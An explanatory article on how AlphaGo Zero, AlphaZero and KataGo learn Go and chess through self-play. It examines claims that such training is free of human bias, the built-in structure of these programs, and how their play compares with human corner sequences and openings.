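# Self-play without human games in Go and chess, and the blind spots it left

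## How does a program learn Go or chess by playing against itself?

In self-play, a game-playing program generates its own training data by playing against itself. The method became widely known in 2017, when the London company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games. DeepMind's earlier Go programs had started by learning to imitate the moves in records of human games. Later in 2017, DeepMind extended the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, under the name AlphaZero.

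AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped some human habits of play and arrived at others on their own, but their way of training also leaves errors. The best-documented errors are in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although most amateurs can beat them. A blind spot here is a class of positions that a program systematically misjudges but much weaker players judge correctly. Understanding the evidence requires some knowledge of the rules of Go and the training procedure.

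### Rules and terms of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Black moves first, and either player may pass. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board.

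```
 before              after
. . . . .          . . . . .
. . X . .          . . X . .
. X O . .          . X . X .
. . X . .          . . X . .
. . . . .          . . . . .
```

X is Black and O is White. A single stone in the open has four liberties, and Black has occupied three of the white stone's, leaving only the point to its right. Black can remove the stone by playing there. If it is White's turn, White can play there first, forming a two-stone group with three liberties.

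Running away does not always save a group. In a ladder, each extension gives the fleeing group only two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. The chase zigzags across the board and ends with a capture at the edge, unless the fleeing stones first reach a friendly stone that gives them extra liberties. A stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide a fight in one corner.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. If a white group has one eye and Black has filled every liberty outside it, Black can play inside the eye and capture the group. Two separate eyes make the group safe, because a black stone in either eye would have no liberties, while the other eye would still give the white group one. Players call a group alive if the opponent can never capture it and dead if its owner cannot save it, and they call the subject life and death. When neighbouring black and white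 groups each lack two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and counting those liberties usually shows who will win.

In Go, if Black captures a single stone and White immediately captures one back, the earlier position can return, and the two could repeat this forever. The ko rule forbids that immediate recapture, so White has to play elsewhere first, preferably making a threat that Black must answer. Superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

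The game ends when both players pass. Under area scoring, each player gets one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround, and White receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. People usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs often use the Tromp–Taylor rules instead, a form of area scoring that counts the board as it stands, so a player who wants credit for dead stones has to capture them.

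In Go, a joseki is an established sequence of moves in a corner, and handicap stones are extra stones that a weaker player puts on the board before play begins. In chess, each kind of piece moves in its own way, the aim is to trap the enemy king, and many games between strong players end in a draw.

### The first AlphaGo programs

Chess programs had long searched through possible continuations and used a formula to score the resulting positions. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), Go programs improved greatly with Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006 and samples promising continuations instead of trying them all. They then stalled at a strong amateur level until AlphaGo.

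The first AlphaGo had two neural networks. Its policy network gave a probability for each possible move, and its value network estimated the result of a position. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through reinforcement learning, which adjusted it according to wins and losses. It then played games against itself, and the value network learned to predict who would win them. During a match, a tree search used the policy network to narrow the choice of moves. It judged positions with the value network and with rollouts, quick simulated games that a simpler program plays to the end.

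Four versions appear in the literature. The hardware column gives what each used while playing: graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

| Version | Known for | Start of training | Network and search | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | Human expert moves | Two networks, rollouts | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Human expert moves | Two larger networks, rollouts | 48 TPUs |
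| AlphaGo Master | Beat leading professionals online, January 2017 | Human games | One network, handcrafted inputs, rollouts | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learned without human games, 2017 | Random weights | One network, stones on the board as input, no rollouts | 4 TPUs |

Master is the program most similar to AlphaGo Zero, with the same network architecture and learning algorithm. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Master started from human games, but it also kept the handcrafted inputs and rollouts of AlphaGo Lee. A difference in strength between Master and AlphaGo Zero therefore cannot be attributed to the human games alone.

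### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero consists of one neural network and a tree search. The network takes a position *s*, represented by the stones in the current position and the seven before it, and the colour to move. It produces two outputs, written (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ stands for all the network's adjustable weights. The policy output p contains 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The value output v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. People still speak of a policy network and a value network, although a single network now produces both outputs.

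Training then runs as follows.

1. The weights start as random numbers, so the first games look like random play.
2. At every move the program searches ahead from the current position, with 1,600 simulations that take about 0.4 seconds. The search yields a new set of move probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from these.
3. The game continues until both sides pass, one side resigns, or the move count reaches 722. The program scores the final board under the Tromp–Taylor rules.
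4. For every position in the game the program stores three things: the position *s*, the search probabilities π, and the winner z, which is +1 if the player to move at *s* went on to win and −1 otherwise.
5. The training process draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts θ so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
6. After every 1,000 training steps the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of games, and the loop returns to step 2.

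Resignation saves computing time, but if a program resigns too early, the game ends without showing that it could have won. DeepMind therefore switched resignation off in 10% of the games and set the threshold for resigning so that fewer than 5% of resignations would come in winnable games.

Step 5 minimises a single quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual winner z and the prediction v. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move then lost, this term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second term, the cross-entropy, compares the search's move probabilities with the network's. It multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds the products and changes the sign. If the search gave a move 80% and the network gave it 10%, that move adds about 1.84 to the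 loss, compared with about 0.18 if the network had also given it 80%. The last term multiplies ‖θ‖², the sum of the squares of all the weights, by a small constant c, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This term keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

The loop can improve the program because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose unaided. The network learns to imitate the search, so the next search starts from a better network. Silver and colleagues treat this as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between judging a way of playing and improving it. The program learns what is good or bad only from the final scores of games between copies of itself.

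### How the search chooses what to examine

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree whose branches are possible moves. Each simulation walks down from the current position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the search passes the value v back up the path. For each move *a* from a position *s*, the tree records how many simulations have gone through it, N(s, a), and the average of the values found beneath it, Q(s, a). It also keeps the probability P(s, a) that the network first gave to the move. On the way down, the simulation always takes the move with the highest sum Q + U, where

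U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum Σ runs over all moves *b* from the same position, so the square root grows with the total number of simulations there. The constant c sets how much the search explores and is different from the c in the loss. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well. U is higher for moves to which the network gave a high probability, and it shrinks as that move is simulated more.

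In an invented example with c = 1, move A has P = 0.5, N = 60 and Q = 0.1 after 100 simulations, for a total of about 0.18. Move B has P = 0.05 and no simulations yet, so its Q counts as 0 and its U is 0.5. The search therefore tries B next. If the network values the resulting position at −0.4, B's total drops to about −0.15. As long as A's average value stays the same, the search will not return to B until it has run more than 400 simulations from the original position. The search can correct the network's initial rating of a move, but it also relies on the network's values to choose which moves to explore, so a wrong value can keep it from exploring a good move for a long time.

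When the simulations end, the search converts its counts into probabilities, with each move's π proportional to N raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a parameter called the temperature. The number of simulations a program runs to choose a move is called its visit count, or visits. More visits mean stronger play. A program with no search plays the move with the highest p or draws one from p.

A program that always played its favourite move would see the same few games again and again. AlphaGo Zero avoids this in two ways. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game τ is 1, so the program draws each move in proportion to its visits; from then on it takes the most visited move. At the root of the tree, the position actually on the board, the program also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities:

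P(s, a) = 0.75 · p_a + 0.25 · η_a

The values η come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities that add up to one. DeepMind set its parameter to 0.03, which puts most of the noise on a few moves that differ from one search to the next. The search can therefore try any legal move and still reject it.

DeepMind ran the procedure twice. The first run produced 4.9 million games in about 3 days, or roughly 19 per second, using a network built from 20 repeated units called residual blocks. The second run started again from random weights with a 40-block network and produced 29 million games in about 40 days.

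### From Go to chess and shogi

Some of this procedure relied on peculiarities of Go. A Go board looks the same after a quarter turn or in a mirror, every stone obeys the same rule, and with a komi of 7.5 one side always wins. Chess pawns move only forward, a queen can cross the board in one move, and many games end level. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, therefore altered the algorithm so that one version could serve all three games:

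- AlphaZero predicts the expected result, with 0 for a draw, where AlphaGo Zero predicted the chance of winning.
- It makes no use of symmetry. AlphaGo Zero had trained on eight rotated and mirrored copies of each position and had also turned the board at random during search.
- It keeps one network and updates it continually. The 400-game test and the 55% threshold disappear, and the newest weights always generate the games.
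- It uses the same search settings for every game, apart from the exploration noise, which DeepMind scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

A separate network still had to learn each game from random weights. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks, and each run lasted 700,000 training steps. In chess, the trained AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, which evaluated positions using human-designed features. AlphaZero needs far fewer because its network concentrates the search on a small number of continuations. Its strength therefore depends heavily on which continuations the network has learned to favor.

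### KataGo and the reasons for studying it

DeepMind described these programs in detail. According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), it released neither source code nor network weights, but outsiders could build a similar system from the papers by making some assumptions of their own. Volunteers did so with Leela Zero for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess, and Facebook did so with ELF OpenGo. In the tests that *Impartial Games* (2022) describes, Leela Chess Zero replicated AlphaZero's performance against Stockfish 8 on comparable hardware. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a third-party version of AlphaZero because the original implementation is still not public.

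KataGo is the strongest of the open Go programs in this family. David Wu developed it with computing resources from his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, kept the core of the design: random weights at the start, no human games, a tree search with the same Q + U rule, and a network that learns from the search and the winner. He aimed to reduce the computation needed. The main run took 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. He estimates this at about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with about 74 for ELF OpenGo, which KataGo surpassed.

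Part of the saving comes from inputs specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had to count a group's liberties from the positions of the stones alone. KataGo's network receives markers for stones with one, two or three liberties, for stones that a ladder can capture, and for points that the ko or superko rule forbids. It also receives a map of areas that are safe for one side even if that side passes for the rest of the game. Further inputs give the komi and the rules, because Wu varied both, as well as the board size, during training.

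The network also has more to predict than the result of the game. A loss is recorded only as −1, which doesn't show which part of the board went wrong. Wu therefore trained KataGo to predict who would own each point at the end, the final score, and the opponent's reply to the current move. If the network misjudges a corner, the ownership target corrects its prediction for that corner. To measure the effect, Wu repeated the first two days or so of training with single components removed. To reach the same strength, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training without the ownership and score targets, about 1.55 times without the inputs specific to Go and two small adjustments to passing, and about 1.60 times without a component that gives parts of the network a summary of the whole board. The network's standard layers combine information only from neighbouring points, and Wu reasoned that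 they struggle when distant parts of the board affect each other.

Wu also changed how KataGo explores moves. In informal tests, he noticed that random noise sometimes led the search to try a good move, but the search dropped it too early to show that it was good because the network's first evaluation was negative. KataGo therefore gives each move tried at the root a minimum number of simulations. Before training, it subtracts the extra simulations so that the network does not learn to recommend moves that were searched only because of the minimum.

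The program has been trained much further since 2019. Wu's first long series of runs ended in June 2020, and the KataGo project has since continued the training on volunteers' computers. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest network at the time of their experiments had trained on 56.6 million games over at least 15,881 GPU-days, more than thirty times the computing used in the original run.

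They chose KataGo as a target because it was the strongest Go program available to the public, and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Its openness also helped, because anyone can run KataGo's network on any position to see which moves and values it gives. The project has also released the networks from its whole training history, so an experimenter can start against a weak early version and move up. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) calls KataGo the closest practical precedent for training self-play systems on a small budget.

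KataGo is an inexact stand-in for AlphaZero because it uses extra inputs and training targets. Wang and colleagues argue that their attack method could in principle be built on any training system of this type. Outsiders cannot directly test whether a particular weakness of KataGo also exists in DeepMind's own programs.

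## What have people meant by calling such training free of human bias?

### The claims, 2017 to 2026

DeepMind's statements in 2017 were mostly about playing strength. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues say that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even reliable data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". On 18 October 2017, David Silver and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote for the public in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new technique was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

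Both statements describe how human data limits a program, which leaves open the possibility that a program trained without such data can have faults of its own. Some commentators went further. A commentary published by the World Economic Forum (2017) that October praised "pure reinforcement learning, uncorrupted by any human guidance". This wording implies that human guidance damages what a program learns as well as limiting it.

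The best-known version of this claim is about chess. In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, a December 2018 editorial for *Science*, the former world champion Garry Kasparov observed that programs usually reflect the "priorities and prejudices of programmers". He added that because AlphaZero programs itself, he would say that "its style reflects the truth". Hassabis (2018) quoted the sentence on Twitter and called it "awesome words".

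In DeepMind's papers, the human influence was the games people had played, which the first AlphaGo learned to imitate. Kasparov had in mind the preset evaluation functions and large libraries of opening moves that programmers supplied to Stockfish and Fritz, the programs he was comparing with AlphaZero. He ended with a warning, which Hassabis did not quote, that machine learning is imperfect even in chess and that programs will sometimes miss exceptions to the rules they follow.

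Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that an agent trained to imitate human thought may inherit "flawed assumptions or inherent biases". They suggest that an agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago through Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton want AI systems to do the same. They also argue that if rewards come from a human rater who judges actions before anyone sees their consequences, the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. They call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling".

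Silver and Sutton cite AlphaZero as a system that discovered new strategies for itself. They also concede that self-play succeeded on closed problems with precisely defined rewards but did not carry over to open-ended ones. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos raised a similar doubt in 2017, in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*.

Silver has since built a company on the idea. Kahn (2026) reported in January that he had left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April, Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor in Ineffable, described the company's aim as systems that "learn beyond the limits of human-generated data".

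### Three meanings of "bias"

Claims that such training is free of human bias mix up habits copied from humans, systematic errors and built-in leanings. A program can have any one of these without the others.

A copied habit is a preference a program has because people played that way in its training data. Joseki are the obvious example in Go. For comparison with AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games, using nearly the same loss. They gave the human player's move a probability of 1 and every other move 0, in place of the search probabilities π. Suppose strong players chose a joseki move in 70% of the recorded games that reached a position. The policy part of the loss is then lowest when the network also gives that move a probability of 70%, whether or not it is the best move.

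A habit copied from human games is not necessarily bad. AlphaGo Zero played several common human joseki (standard corner sequences) during training, although it had never seen a human game. One program can therefore copy a sequence that another discovers independently, and we can only tell which happened if we know how the program learned it.

A systematic error is a misjudgment in the same direction across a whole class of positions, measured against best play. Write v(s) for the network's value of a position and v\*(s) for the result if both sides played perfectly from there. For a class of positions C, the error is

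error(C) = average of [v(s) − v\*(s)] over all positions s in C

Because values lie between −1 and +1, this average can range from −2 to +2. A moderate figure may only mean that the network gives values near 0, which indicate an uncertain result. A figure close to 2 means that the network rates positions as almost certain wins when they are all lost, as happens with blind spots.

AlphaGo Zero made a mistake that had no human source. After ten hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often included a move that Silver and colleagues describe as weak. The program had learned this preference from its own games, and further training replaced it. Errors in a finished program are harder to confirm, because nobody knows the result of perfect play from most positions on a full-sized board. Researchers need positions simple enough to work out completely, or an opponent that repeatedly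 beats the program, as in the attacks on KataGo.

In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledge that a deep network "may also introduce spurious approximation errors", but they argue that these tend to cancel out because Monte Carlo tree search averages the values of many positions. Averaging can remove scattered errors, but not systematic ones. In an invented example, four positions all deserve a value of 0.2. If the network gives them 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1, the average is exactly right. If it gives all four 0.5, the average is too high by 0.3, and adding more positions with the same error doesn't help.

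The same paper uses the word "biases" for faults of the network. AlphaGo Zero rotated or mirrored the board at random before each evaluation, so that the result would be "averaged over different biases". The rules of Go treat a position and its mirror image the same, but a trained network may value them differently. This precaution only helps with errors that depend on the board's orientation.

A built-in bias comes from the design of the network, the training algorithm or the data that the algorithm generates. For example, the network's convolutional layers apply the same small pattern detector at every point of the board. Silver and colleagues explain that this suits Go because the rules are the same at every point and liberties depend on adjacent points. The design makes it easy to learn that a local shape means the same thing wherever it appears. It suits ladders less well, since a distant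 stone can decide them. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn them early. The network's design may be part of the reason, but the AlphaGo Zero paper reports the delay as a surprise and does not explain it.

A built-in leaning can also be harmless. DeepMind chose to train AlphaGo Zero on a signal of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so a win by half a point counts the same as a win by 30, and training does not favor the larger margin. If the program gives up points near the end of a game and still wins, it has made no error by the standard of best play, though people watching may think it is playing badly.

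AlphaGo Zero cannot copy the habits of human players, because it starts from random weights and learns only from its own games. This follows from the training method, without any experiment, and is also true of KataGo. But a program trained this way can still be wrong in its evaluations of positions, since errors can arise in games between two copies of the same program. It could also have built-in biases that come from its network and algorithm rather than from human games.

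### Was AlphaGo Zero a blank slate?

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate", and the press repeated the phrase. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* reported that the program "began as a blank slate, knowing only the rules of Go". The methods section of the AlphaGo Zero paper is more exact. There Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they did build in:

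1. **The rules.** The program knows which moves are legal, what position follows from each move, and when a game is over. The search uses this knowledge to look ahead.
2. **Tromp–Taylor scoring.** Training games and searches use these rules because human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. Matches used Chinese rules.
3. **A grid-shaped input.** The network receives the position as a 19 × 19 image, so its structure matches the board.
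4. **Symmetries.** Training uses rotated and mirrored copies of each position. The network also sees the board from the point of view of the player to move, since apart from komi the rules treat the two colours alike.

Silver and colleagues' list for AlphaZero leaves out the symmetries and adds the scaling of the exploration noise. It also includes a maximum length for chess and shogi games, based on typical game length, after which a game counts as a draw.

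The psychologist Gary Marcus thought that such lists left out the most important items. His *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats what a person or machine can do as a function of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing a problem, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing in the first three, but AlphaGo Zero has plenty. DeepMind's programmers supplied the tree search, which the program did not learn from its games, as well as the convolutional layers, the use of symmetry, the board and the rules. They also knew Go well. One of the AlphaGo Zero paper's authors was the European champion Fan Hui, and ten had worked on the first AlphaGo.

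Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which learned from pixels and the score and had no game rules, tree search or representation made for a particular game. He suspects that DeepMind tried that system on Go and that it failed, and he infers that AlphaGo Zero owes part of its strength to its extra built-in structure. He has no evidence that DeepMind ran such a test, but his conclusion is plausible anyway, given how much the search adds. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without. A gap of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

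Marcus also cites David Wolpert's 1996 No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. Each has to go beyond its examples in some way, and that way depends on the algorithm, so a learning program with no built-in leanings is impossible. Marcus thinks AI needs more built-in structure, and he praises AlphaGo Zero for "building in the right stuff to begin with".

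Marcus and Silver's team disagree partly about what counts as human knowledge. Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge that someone would have to replace for the program to learn a different game of the same general type. Their list omits tree search because the same search also works for chess. Marcus counts everything the program did not learn itself, including methods that work for many games.

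DeepMind's paper also contains the main reply to Marcus, which is that none of the listed knowledge covers how to play *well*. The rules determine who has won a finished game, but not which opening moves are good or which groups are worth saving. Earlier Go programs had rules of thumb for this. For example, they all ruled out filling in their own eyes, since doing so usually kills a living group. AlphaGo Zero may play any legal move, including that one, and has to learn through self-play that it is a mistake.

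The training history supports this reply. AlphaGo Zero had the rules, the scoring, the grid, the symmetries and the tree search from the start, but its first games still looked random. After three hours of training, it chased captures greedily, like a human beginner. So its later skill must have come from training, even if the built-in structure made that training possible.

Later programs also relied on less built-in knowledge. AlphaZero made no use of the board's symmetries and still won 60 of 100 games of Go against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It trained on larger batches of positions, so the match does not isolate the effect of symmetry, but it shows that a program can reach this level without it. According to an interview with Silver in Communications of the ACM, later versions eventually learned "without even knowing the rules". The best-known of these,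 MuZero, learned its own model for looking ahead, but its designers still supplied the tree search and the network architecture, so Marcus's objection holds for those parts.

The reply defends the claim that DeepMind did not teach its programs human strategy, but it does not address built-in leanings. A design that contains no advice about good moves can still make some facts about Go easier to learn than others. KataGo has more built in than either DeepMind program, including Wu's markers for liberties and ladders. Human players look for liberties and ladders too, although the markers do not indicate which move to choose. When KataGo misjudges a position, the cause could be these inputs, the network's design or the games it played against itself.

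## What changed in Go when human games were left out?

AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than DeepMind's earlier programs, which had started from human games. During training it found many of the corner sequences that professionals play, but it came to favour others that they did not know. DeepMind changed other things at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from leaving out human games.

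### Imitation against self-play

Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to imitate people, which provides the most direct comparison. After three days of training on amateur games from the online server KGS, it correctly predicted 60.4% of the moves in KGS games it had not trained on. The first AlphaGo's network design had predicted 55.9%.

Combined with a tree search, the imitator was at first much the better player, since AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. Within 24 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was beating it. Silver and colleagues also tested the networks on professional games from the website GoKifu:

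| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator, 20 blocks, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual results, divided by four so that it lies between 0 and 1. A network that called every game even would have an error of 0.25. Silver and colleagues write that the imitator was better at predicting the results of professional games, but their own figures show that it was worse at this and better at predicting the professionals' moves.

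A difference in training partly explains that second result. A network that learns from a fixed set of games can memorise who won each one, so Silver and colleagues gave the value part of the imitator's loss a weight of only 0.01. In AlphaGo Zero's training, the value and policy parts counted equally.

The two players also learned from very different material. The imitator had a fixed collection of amateur games, while AlphaGo Zero had a steady supply of new games and the choices of its own search. The experiment therefore compares imitation alone with reinforcement learning. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol used imitation first and then reinforcement learning. The imitator's defeat doesn't show that starting with human games makes a program weaker if it then trains by self-play.

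### The matches against earlier AlphaGos

AlphaGo Zero outperformed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the 2016 match in Seoul, with two hours of thinking time per player. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games.

AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, was a harder opponent. The larger, 40-block AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, again with two hours per player.

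DeepMind also ran a faster tournament, with five seconds per move, and calculated Elo ratings from the results:

| Program | Elo rating | Started from human games |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 blocks) | 5,185 | No |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Yes |

No human player has had a rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025). Ratings as high as 5,185 can only come from programs playing other programs, since people would lose every game. DeepMind included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in its calculation to tie the scale to human players.

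An Elo gap converts into an expected share of wins. If one player is rated *d* points above another, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is 327 points above Master's 4,858. The formula converts that gap to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 0.152), or about 87%, close to the 89% that AlphaGo Zero won in the slower match. The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would give only 69%. That looks like a slip, since the paper also equates a gap of 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, and the formula gives 76% for that gap with 10 but 62% with *e*.

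### How much of the gain comes from leaving out human games?

More than three-quarters of the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero came without giving up human games. AlphaGo Zero's rating is 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's, and Master, which started from human games as AlphaGo Lee did, is rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee.

Network design may explain much of that. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million games, all from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero, and gave each the same search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's network design with residual blocks raised the rating by more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added roughly another 600. These gains don't carry over exactly to other programs, but together they are about as large as the gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master, so the 100–0 result is poor evidence about the effect of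 leaving out human games.

The match against Master is better evidence because the two programs were so similar. But the 327-point gap is the combined effect of Master's initial training on human games, its handcrafted inputs and its rollouts, and some of these may have worked in opposite directions. If the handcrafted inputs helped Master, for example, the other two differences together lowered its rating by more than 327 points. If the rollouts made it weaker, the training on human games lowered its rating by less than 327 points, or even raised it.

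The result also depends on when DeepMind stopped training. Engelking (2017), in *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, reported that AlphaGo Zero needed 21 days to overtake Master. If the second run had ended after 20 days, Master, which started from human games, would still have been stronger.

A clean test would train two identical programs by self-play for the same length of time, one starting from random weights and the other from the imitator's. None of DeepMind's matches made this comparison. They showed that a program can become superhuman at Go without human games, which many people had doubted, but not whether human games would have held AlphaGo Zero back, or by how much.

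### The corner sequences

Joseki are the best place to look for a change of style, because people have recorded and refined them for centuries. DeepMind tracked them through the three-day run, along with the general character of the games:

| Training time | AlphaGo Zero's games against itself |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Both sides chase captures, like human beginners |
| 10 hours | The most frequent corner sequence contains a weak move |
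| 19 hours | The games show the basics of life and death, influence and territory |
| 47 hours | The most frequent corner sequence is the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play |
| 70 hours | A balanced game has several battles and a complicated ko fight, and White wins by half a point |

Players name corner points by their distance from the two nearest edges. In the 3-3 invasion, one player has a stone on the 4-4 point and the other plays diagonally behind it, on the 3-3 point. The invader usually gets the corner, and the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation and came to prefer it to the one professionals knew.

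The weak move at ten hours is probably the one DeepMind's plots label "1-1 point", the very corner of the board. A stone there has only two liberties and surrounds almost no territory.

Silver and colleagues also picked five joseki from professional play, including the small avalanche and "attach and draw back", and recorded when each first appeared in the self-play games. A first appearance is a weak test of discovery because the program might never play the sequence again, so the paper also plots how often each one occurred. None of the five human joseki exceeds 0.4% on these plots, and even the sequences that AlphaGo Zero favoured stay below 3.5%. Go allows so many continuations that even the most common sequence can be rare.

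*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a later interview in which David Silver says that AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that humans played, then discarded some in favour of its own. His example is the knight's move pincer, in which a player answers an approach to a corner stone by attacking the approaching stone from the other side. The published timeline supports this order, with human joseki first and new variations later, but it includes only five human sequences, which is too few to show that AlphaGo Zero discovered every human joseki.

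AlphaGo Zero also discovered concepts more general than joseki. Silver and colleagues list opening strategy, tactics, life and death, ko, endgame play, capturing races, good shape, influence, territory and the initiative (*sente*). They judged this from the games and give no measurement of when each concept appeared. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later than the rest.

### Did the new style come from leaving out human games?

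The most famous unconventional move in computer Go came from AlphaGo, a program that had learned from people. Move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Silver recalls that Go players were so shocked they thought the operator might have made a mistake.

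AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. It still chose the move, because its search and later training could override the patterns it had learned from human games. Training first on human games therefore doesn't tie a program to human conventions. It may make some unusual moves harder to find, since the search starts with moves the network rates as likely, but DeepMind did not measure how much harder.

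AlphaGo Zero's new corner variations show that a program trained without human games can find moves that professionals had missed. Here too, it is unclear whether leaving out human games made the difference, because a program like Master might also have found these moves with equal training.

### What rediscovery implies

Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he said after the loss that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". If he had been right, AlphaGo Zero's play should have ended up having little in common with human play.

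The self-taught network's first choice matched the professional's move in 49% of positions. Chance cannot explain this, because a typical position has many dozens of legal moves. Some of the agreement is unsurprising because some moves are forced. For example, almost anyone will save a large group under immediate threat. But no rule of Go forces players into particular joseki, and a program that had never seen human games would have had no reason to play those sequences if they were only fashions.

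The larger network, which trained for longer, matched professionals' moves in 51.3% of positions, slightly more often than the smaller one. The networks differed in both size and training time, so the cause is uncertain. Still, this stronger version of AlphaGo Zero had not moved away from human play overall.

Human games from before the computer era are further evidence of this. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis that replayed matches from the last 300 years through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The later the match, the more often the program chose the same move as the human player. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such programs became publicly available, but players had already been moving towards the program's choices for generations without a strong program to copy.

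Beheim uses self-taught programs as a natural experiment on the history of Go. Human openings developed through a series of accidents, including wars, the opening of Japan to foreign trade and the rise of professional play. If a program that shares none of that history arrives at similar openings, the structure of the game must have helped shape them. Beheim concludes that human players and programs have converged, and he sees a similar overlap in chess openings.

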